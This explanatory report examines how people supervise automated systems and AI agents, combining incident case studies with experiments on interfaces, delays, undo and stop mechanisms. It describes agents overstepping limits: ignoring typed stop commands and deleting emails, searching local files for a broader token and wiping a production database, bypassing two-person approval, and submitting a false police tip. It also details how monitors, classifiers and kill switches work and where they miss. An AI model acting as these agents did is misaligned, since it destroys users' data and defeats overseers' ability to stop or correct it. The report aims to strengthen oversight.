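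Knight's own staff were in a position to catch this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, people noticed that something was wrong but could not work out what. While they searched for the cause, the system kept trading and lost roughly $10 million a minute. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

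Lack of time does not explain why Knight's staff failed to catch the problem before the market opened. After it opened, they used their expertise to form a plausible but wrong theory, which they tested on a live system. Halting the router before diagnosing the problem would have required much less understanding. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures to guide its employees through such an incident.

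### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg |
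| 1.2 seconds before | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design delays emergency action for a second |
| About 1 second before | The operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It kept switching between classifications, including "vehicle" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path.

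The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. An operator who relied on the alert had 0.2 seconds to respond, while drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. How long the operator had to intervene therefore depended on whether she was watching the road or waiting for the car to warn her.

The board blamed the operator's distraction, but also Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

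Experience with a system can make this kind of inattention more likely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. In 2016, his car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

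### Stop commands that did not work

Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting the messages anyway.

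Yue saw what was happening, understood it and decided to stop it. She twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down the agent's processes. Wang and colleagues report that by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, has a more cautious account, in which the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails.

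She knew enough about AI to tell the agent to stop, but the command had no effect. A typed "stop" reaches an agent through the same channel as any other instruction, so it works only if the agent obeys it, whereas shutting down the process works either way. Someone who had practised halting this agent might have gone straight to the computer and lost fewer emails.

Yue was not reckless to trust the agent. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had earned her trust by handling a test inbox well for weeks. That was useful evidence about ordinary sorting, but it gave her little reason to find out whether she could stop the agent in an emergency.

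### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its recent backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The AI agent ran into a problem with its login credentials during a routine task. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched local files for another way to get access and found a token, a digital key, with broad powers. It used the token to send a single deletion command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, which carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

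The intervention window may have been longer than nine seconds. A supervisor who saw the agent searching for credentials could have become suspicious before it sent the command. But a supervisor who noticed nothing until the deletion began may have had no time to intervene, because Railway already had the command. A faster reaction would help only before the agent sent the command, and only if somebody was reading the log and recognised that the search was dangerous.

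The danger would have been hard to recognise. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the company had not realised the token allowed this kind of access. An experienced engineer who saw the agent pick up a token meant for managing web domains might reasonably have let it continue.

The Verge also advises caution about the details, since some come from a confession the agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not match what caused its behaviour, so the confession is much weaker evidence than a log of the agent's commands. The damage was also less permanent than early reports suggested. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, and the company eventually recovered its data.

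### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Anthropic has reported cases from its own tests in which an agent acted on real websites and nobody noticed for weeks. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four types of behaviour, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data, and submitting sensitive forms.

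One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

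Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either, because it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

A detective would probably have seen that the tip the model sent to the police was worthless, and an Anthropic researcher would have known that the model should not have sent it. Their expertise could not help until someone read the tip. Someone would have had to stop the model within moments to prevent the submission, but there was plenty of time to warn the police before they acted on it. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

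Reading every record of an agent's work would take a person far too long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. An initial scan narrowed these to 9.2 million. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude read them instead. An earlier, narrower search had missed a break-in from January 2026, which the company did not discover until at least August.

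### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns across many more cases, starting with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and other automation. They searched for known agent products, records tagged as "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 records against the news reports behind them and kept 695 in which a real agent had failed in its dealings with people.

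They sorted the failures into 12 types, and one incident could belong to several. They also classified the agent's autonomy at the moment of failure as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. To test whether the categories were clear, two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement was 0.95 for autonomy and 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

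Five of the 12 types correspond closely to the steps in catching an error or to what happens after a supervisor misses one. The percentages in the table are shares of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents.

| Type of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user could not tell what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
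| The error was visible, but there was no chance to intervene in time | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could properly undo or correct the harm | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Of the 60 cases with no time to intervene, which include PocketOS, 54 involved high autonomy. This follows partly from the definitions, since a user who takes part in every contribution usually has a chance to object before anything happens. One of the six exceptions was a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had been played. It left no time to intervene because the error became visible only when it reached the public.

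Many of the incidents have little to do with supervising a fast agent. The 42 failed stops or handovers include Yue's, but also cases where chatbots kept making sexual advances after users objected. The 152 unnoticed errors include invented references in a consulting firm's report to the Australian government, which an academic outside the firm spotted after publication. A case closer to a supervisor's work involved an agent that wrote an access check backwards, so the check admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went into use with that flaw.

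Requiring approval did not always prevent harm. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the usual rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on without anyone asking a second engineer for approval, so a reviewer's skill could not have helped. The deletion took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

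### Why the counts are not rates

Yue's well-documented case is enough to prove that a person can recognise an error, order the agent to stop and still lose data. Even many such cases would not show how often supervisors succeed, because a harmful action that somebody stops rarely becomes a public incident.

Suppose that two companies each appear in the databases ten times.

| | Company A | Company B |
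|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that agents began | 1,000 | 20 |
| Actions that supervisors stopped | 990 | 10 |
| Actions that did harm and became public | 10 | 10 |
| Share that supervisors stopped | 99% | 50% |

These invented companies have identical public records, although A's supervisors are far better at catching errors. B's agents may still be safer, since they attempted far fewer harmful actions. Incident databases do not contain the figures in the first two rows, which a reader would need to tell the companies apart.

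The same problem affects the 54 incidents at high autonomy, so the 22% figure does not measure how often autonomous agents act faster than their supervisors can respond, or even what share of the agents' failures happen this way. Wang and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusions from the sizes of their counts. The databases over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and a nine-second deletion is more likely to be reported than a command that an engineer cancelled. The high-autonomy cases also come mostly from the later years of a record that runs from 2016 to 2026, so some of the differences may reflect changes in products or reporting.

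The collection is incomplete, even as a list of reported incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the other unselected records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases.

Many incidents probably never reached either database. Of the records with "agent" in the title that the researchers compared, one database had 20 and the other 16, with only six in common. If each database had picked up incidents independently of the other, the total number would be about

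20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

compared with the 30 different incidents they actually contained. The true total is probably higher, because a dramatic incident is likely to enter both databases and a dull one neither. This is only a rough estimate from a small sample, and it leaves out incidents that nobody reported publicly.

Companies have much better records, but they choose what to disclose. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, who welcomed Anthropic's disclosure of its agents' actions but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

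The records also contain little information about expertise. Wang and colleagues coded the type of failure and the level of autonomy, but not the supervisor's knowledge or experience. They point out that neither database records the agent's autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether there was an approval step. Without these details or a record of the errors that supervisors caught, nobody can use the databases to compare experts with beginners.

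### How hindsight changes a warning

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes earlier signs look clearer than they were. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who had learned that the British won put the chance of a British victory at more than half, compared with about a third among readers who did not know the outcome. In a further experiment, knowing the outcome still influenced people when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

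Experts also let outcomes influence how they judge decisions. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been harmed. Different reviewers saw the same case with either a temporary or a permanent injury. The share who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A supervisor whose agent deletes a database may therefore get a harsher review than one who made the same decision but was lucky.

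Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious warning now that we know what Power Peg did. To judge what they meant that morning, an investigator would need to know how often similar emails had arrived without trouble following. Suppose they appeared on one ordinary day in 20 and before every disaster, and that a disaster happened once in 2,000 days. Staff would then see them on about 100 harmless days for each disastrous one, so the chance of disaster on a day with emails would be about 1%.

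Even so, a 1% chance of losing $460 million is an expected loss of $4.6 million, so somebody should have spent a few minutes reading the emails. But a large firm's systems may produce hundreds of kinds of routine message, and the staff had to choose which to read before the market opened, without the investigator's knowledge of which one mattered.

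## Trials of interfaces and training meant to improve oversight

Knight Capital's staff needed a reason to read 97 emails before the market opened, and Summer Yue needed a command that would always stop her agent, so the same remedy would not have helped both. A new display or training course usually improves one or two of the steps between the first sign of a harmful action and a successful stop, and the supervisor can still fail at the others. A trial should therefore measure the errors people catch, the false alarms they raise and the time they spend. Many trials omit at least one of these measures, and few have tested experts.

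### Planted errors

Because weapons are rare in passengers' bags, airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a bag. A screener who flags it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require these systems. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

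The tests may also help screeners find real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 practice displays with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the original 250. Showing the practice displays together halfway through worked about as well as scattering them throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 to decide that a display had no T.

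That is a small drawback, given that most remedies have failed to solve the problem, including, as Becker and colleagues note, showing people which areas they had not yet looked at.

But the tests mainly helped people find what the tests contained. When students searched for two letters at once, their improvement at finding each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. An administrator who regularly sees planted requests with the wrong database name would probably get better at spotting wrong names, but she might not get better at noticing that an agent has switched off a security check.

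Planted requests would also change how readily she should refuse. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and her company adds 20 tests to every 1,000 real requests. About 2% of the requests she sees would then call for refusal. If she treats tests and real requests alike, she should need only about a twentieth as much evidence to refuse as before, according to the formula for sensible flagging. She will catch more harmful requests but also refuse more sound ones. This is useful if complaints about needless halts had made her too reluctant to refuse. The students in Becker and colleagues' study avoided the extra false alarms, perhaps because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it.

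Unlike an approval rate, the results of planted tests reveal how many errors a supervisor misses. If she refuses 44 of 50 harmful test requests, her hit rate is 88%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 94%. (The software must of course block the action if she approves it.)

But the tests have to resemble real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. Screeners there caught 88% of such images. After correcting for the make-up of the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the images had a visual flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners may catch some planted images because they look fake, so the 88% could overstate how often they would catch a real weapon.

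### Manual work and practice with failures

An organisation can have supervisors do the machine's job for a while instead of planting errors for them to catch. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this with the same kind of simplified cockpit tasks they had used to study complacency. In the middle of a 90-minute experiment, some participants took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes and then handed them back. For others, the automation ran throughout.

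All participants caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Those who then took over the gauges manually for a period caught significantly more afterwards than those who did not. The benefit was about the same whether the researchers gave the manual period to everyone in a group or only to those who had been monitoring badly, so an organisation might get it without interrupting its best supervisors.

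Ten minutes in 90 is a lot of time to lose, since the automation does no useful work on that task during the break. The experiment also ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it cannot show how often a supervisor would need another manual period. Watching a few gauges by hand is easy to arrange. An administrator could likewise take over an agent's database clean-up for ten minutes, but she could hardly do the work of five agents at their usual speed.

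Training can also expose supervisors to the machine's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could be wrong, but only half experienced wrong diagnoses during training. Afterwards, the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each student checked before accepting a diagnosis.

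Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked more, although many still did not check everything they needed to. A warning alone was less effective. This is consistent with the Pakistani trial, in which doctors followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training about language models. The experiment recorded what people checked, so it avoids part of Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed error does not prove complacency.

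The experiment is better evidence about checking than about catching errors, because 24 students were too few to establish whether the training prevented wrong decisions. It also tested them soon after training. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task. If the same happens at work, a single training day will not be enough.

None of these experiments compared experienced professionals with beginners. Practice with failures might help experts more, because they already know the subject and only need to learn how the machine fails. It could also help them less, if they have already seen most of its errors.

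### Telling people which cases to doubt

Checking more often takes effort, so supervisors would benefit from knowing which cases need it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A decision aid indicated whether ice was forming on the aircraft's wings or its tail, which call for nearly opposite responses. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment.

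Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those who could see the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, and estimated its accuracy better. This is some of the best evidence that a display can help experts, because the participants were highly qualified and the researchers measured what happened to the aircraft as well as what the pilots believed.

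A confidence display can help only if the system's reported confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong. An agent that has mistaken one database for another may still report full confidence, and the display would then encourage the administrator to approve deleting the wrong database.

Graded alarms apply the same idea to warnings. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, whereas a graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, can distinguish a possible danger from a probable one. Suppose a monitoring program flags 100 of an agent's actions, ten of which are harmful, and the supervisor has time to investigate only 12. If all the alarms look the same, she will find 1.2 harmful actions on average. If the program grades 12 alarms as probable and eight of those are harmful, she will find all eight by investigating those 12, but she will miss the other two.

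Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms on people who were also keeping a marker on a moving target. The alarms helped them divide their attention without necessarily adding to the demands on it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary ones. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, responded to its alarms more often and did better at both monitoring and their other work.

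Letting people check the underlying data improved their responses to both ordinary and graded alarms. Checking hurt their other work only when the alarms were ordinary. This is encouraging for supervisors who have other work to do, but the tasks were artificial and required little professional knowledge.

### Making people think first

A supervisor who sees a confidence display can still accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of slowing people down. In one, participants decided before seeing the AI's decision. In another, they had to click to see it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

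The 199 participants were online workers, not nutritionists. For each pictured meal, they chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates, then picked a substitute. The AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some of the other participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and others worked without AI. The table gives the share who identified the right ingredient to replace.

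| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the prompts more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right, but people with the prompts still did much worse than people without AI. Overall, the prompts made almost no difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with the prompts and 72% without them. If that five-point loss is real, the prompts would reduce overall accuracy for any AI that is wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases.

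If a reliable agent goes wrong once in 1,000 requests and the prompts have the same effects as in the experiment, they would prevent 0.19 bad approvals and cause about 50 mistaken refusals per 1,000 requests. That could be worthwhile for deletions of customer data but not for changes to a draft, so a company could reserve such prompts for actions that would do serious harm if wrongly approved.

None of the three prompts was clearly better than the others. Showing a confidence figure when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve on an explanation alone, in contrast to the result with pilots. The two experiments differed in too many ways to identify the reason, but the pilots' expertise may have helped them use the information.

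Experts may also need more than a prompt to think. The dermatology doctors committed to an answer before seeing the model's, but they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the model's answer differed. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so committing first may still have reduced that share.

### Clearer records of what an agent did

Prompts and confidence displays help little if the error is hard to find in the agent's record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make that record easier to check, running three studies with 12 participants each. The participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, but most of the questions were about everyday matters such as museum prices. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the effect of subject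 expertise.

The first study used the ordinary record from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. The record lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them found the correct answer.

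In the second study, participants used three new kinds of summary to check finished work. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. But the flowchart may have done worst because it draws attention to the agent's process, and people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable.

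The third study compared the ordinary record with a redesign. The redesign marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant evidence. Every participant used both versions. The counts in the table are derived from the study's published averages.

| | Ordinary record | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
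| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the redesign, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. The whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors about 15% faster but did not catch any more of them, and when they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong answer.

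The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the markings by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if that was false. An agent that summarises its own work could make the same mistake. Ticking only requirements that a separate check has confirmed might help more.

These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The plausible range for the time saved on caught errors includes no saving. Participants could also browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

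### Approving or editing the plan

A supervisor could look for errors before the agent starts, when they are easy to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 248 online workers and six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or exchanging money. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six initial plans were flawed.

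All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Averages across the tasks imply that those who could not edit the plan distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the good ones, so their distrust did not indicate which plans were bad (*d′* = 0).

Trusting some of the flawed plans was not unreasonable, since one still led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. But another plan put two currency exchanges into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it never completed the task. Only about 16% of the people who saw that plan but couldn't edit it distrusted it.

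Editing improved the currency plan slightly but made the good plans worse. Average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. In a simple alarm-setting task, the agent got the right result about 92% of the time with its own plan and 79% when people could edit it.

Correcting actions as they ran helped significantly in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the share of correct results rose from about 5% to 23%. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan could not have prevented this error, because it arose only when the agent carried the plan out. Most people let the error through even when they could check each action.

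Involvement at either stage also made the work more demanding. The participants were not experts, and a travel agent might have spotted the wrong itinerary immediately. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so newer agents may make fewer or different mistakes. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test whether people improve an agent's plans before requiring them to approve every plan.

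### Buying time with delays and undo

A supervisor has more time for each decision if the agent asks fewer questions. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted the agent to combine its questions into one interruption. Some also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked permission, instead of only accepting or refusing.

An agent can reduce interruptions further by working on a copy and asking for approval only before it changes the live system. The supervisor then sees the complete change before it takes effect. But one request can contain hundreds of actions, so she may have much more to read. This works best when software can show exactly what would change, as it can for code, and when the agent cannot reach the live system from the copy.

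The software can delay an irreversible action after the agent issues the command. If the harm would otherwise take effect *W* seconds after the first visible sign, a delay of *D* seconds gives the supervisor *W* + *D* seconds to intervene. The table uses the invented times given earlier for the administrator and the newcomer, with an original window of nine seconds.

| Delay | Administrator too late | Newcomer too late |
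|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 minute | 4% | 79% |
| 5 minutes | under 1% | 9% |

A one-minute delay can therefore help the administrator more than further training would, but only if she is watching and the display shows what is about to happen.

Delays need not slow an agent much if the software applies them only to irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample, about 80 of every 10,000 actions were irreversible, so delaying each of those by one minute would add about 80 minutes per 10,000 actions, and the agent could do other work in the meantime. Identifying those actions in advance is difficult, as the engineers at PocketOS discovered when a digital key turned out to allow more than they knew.

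Delaying the agent's action gives the supervisor time to use if something catches her attention. Forcing people to wait before answering, however, did not solve the problem of rare targets, because they can wait without searching any harder.

An undo feature gives supervisors days instead of minutes to correct an error. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the administrator does not have to notice a deletion as it happens. Suppose administrators discover errors after ten days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. Keeping deleted records for a week would save the data in 50% of cases, and keeping them for 30 days would save it in 95%.

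Undo works only if the agent cannot also delete the saved copies, and only for changes that stay within the organisation's control. A company can restore an email that an agent deleted but cannot make a recipient forget one that it sent. Undo would also have done little about the false police tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days, unless the police could still have withdrawn it from every record.

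### How fast a stop needs to be

When an agent's actions can be neither delayed nor undone, the supervisor depends on being able to stop the agent. Yue's typed instructions failed because the agent could ignore them, so a reliable stop has to work outside the conversation. OpenAI has built one for its research, and its *Control Room* (2026) explains that the stop halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards around the stop, including containment in closed environments and monitoring.

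凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room works. Monitoring models examine what a model is doing and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the system marks it as terminated, and the software then refuses the job's next request for output from the model, so the model does not have to cooperate. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

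If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service recovers. This is safer than letting the jobs continue, but one fault could stop a lot of legitimate research. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company uses other controls for its public services.

A thirty-five-second stop is fast enough to prevent some harms but far too slow for others. The hypothetical comparisons below apply a similar stop to cases from other organisations.

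| Harm | Would a 35-second stop help? |
|---|---|
| A mini flash crash lasting 1.5 seconds | No |
| The deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds | Only if someone intervened while the agent was still looking for credentials |
| Knight Capital's trading, which lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes | Yes, but the firm could lose another $6 million before the stop took effect |
| An agent spending hours trying to break into another company's systems | Yes, if someone noticed early |
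| A false tip submitted through a web form | No, unless someone acted before the agent submitted it |

At the speeds measured for coding agents, an agent can write roughly 900 to 1,200 words in 35 seconds, which could include many commands. Halting its output would not cancel commands already sent, so a stop at Knight would also have needed to block orders at the router.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program decides to intervene. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not dismiss the alert as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the activity. Under those targets, an hour could pass before the 35 seconds began. November's system can pause some jobs automatically, so the delay may now be much shorter, but stopping jobs faster helps little while most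 of the time is spent deciding whether to stop them.

An alert can also fail to trigger a stop. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an alert at OpenAI that did not trigger the expected stop as one reason for the company's new procedures. Companies should therefore test the sequence from alert to stop, including the staff who must respond.

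According to the company's developer documentation, OpenAI's monitoring can block further work only when it can link successive requests to the same conversation. For some other requests, it can send an alert but does not stop the conversation, so a developer who assumes that alerts will halt the agent could be mistaken.

When the evidence is unclear, pausing an agent may be more useful than stopping it permanently. In its account of models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it for the user to examine. If the monitor was wrong, the user can let the model continue. The pause gives an expert time to investigate, and because a false alarm doesn't end the job, the monitor can act on weaker evidence.

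### Automatic checks before an action

A program can also decide whether an action runs, instead of asking the user. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests, and Anthropic introduced auto mode to reduce these interruptions without removing every safeguard. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, run immediately. For riskier ones, a separate AI model checks the planned action against the user's request and a set of rules about dangerous actions.

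This model does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It first makes a quick, cautious decision and reasons longer only about actions it initially decides to block. If it still blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to take over.

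Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removed most of the false alarms but let more harmful actions through. By the signal detection formulas, *d′* rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, meaning the complete system was better at separating harmful from harmless actions, and *c* rose from −0.1 to 0.8, meaning it was less likely to block an action. The calculation is rough because the harmful and harmless actions came from different sources.

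If the 17% represents 9 of the 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. Anthropic also used these actions while tuning the quick decision, which could make the system look better than it would on new actions. The collection leaves out any overreaching action that nobody noticed.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the measured rates, auto mode would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. A supervisor who had to approve all 10,000 actions would face more than 200 times as many decisions as one who reviewed only the blocked actions, but she would have a chance to catch the two harmful actions that auto mode would let through.

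No one has measured how many of the same overreaching actions people would miss, so it is unknown whether they would catch more than auto mode. An administrator who would refuse more than 83% of those actions would be a better safeguard, although a much slower one. If she were so fatigued that she refused only half, auto mode would be better. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

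In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for another. The person who gave the instruction has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. She can also use her expertise beforehand to specify which systems the agent may touch and which actions it must never take. The program then applies those rules to every action, including those that happen too quickly for her to read.

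### The designs compared

The table rates the evidence for each design's effect on supervision, which may be weak even when the design is sensible.

| Design | Step it tries to repair | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Noticing | Students found more rare targets, with no clear rise in false alarms | Moderate for errors that resemble the tests, weak for real threats |
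| Periodic manual control | Noticing | People caught more automation failures afterwards | Limited: one short laboratory experiment |
| Practice with failures | Noticing and understanding | Students checked more before accepting a diagnosis | Limited: 24 students, effect on errors uncertain |
| Changing confidence display | Understanding and deciding | Instructor pilots had fewer stalls caused by ice | Moderate: 30 experts in a realistic simulator |
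| Graded alarms | Noticing and deciding | People did better at monitoring and at other work | Moderate in the laboratory, untested here on experts |
| Prompts to think first | Understanding and deciding | 27% correct when the AI was wrong, against 8% without a prompt | Moderate for lay people, weak for experts |
| Redesigned record of actions | Making the sign visible | Faster detection but no more errors caught, and more confidence in wrong answers | Weak: 12 people |
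| Editing the plan | Understanding, before the agent acts | Slightly worse plans and no clear gain in results | Moderate for lay people using an older model |
| Correcting each action | Noticing and deciding | A clear gain in one of six tasks | Moderate for lay people using an older model |
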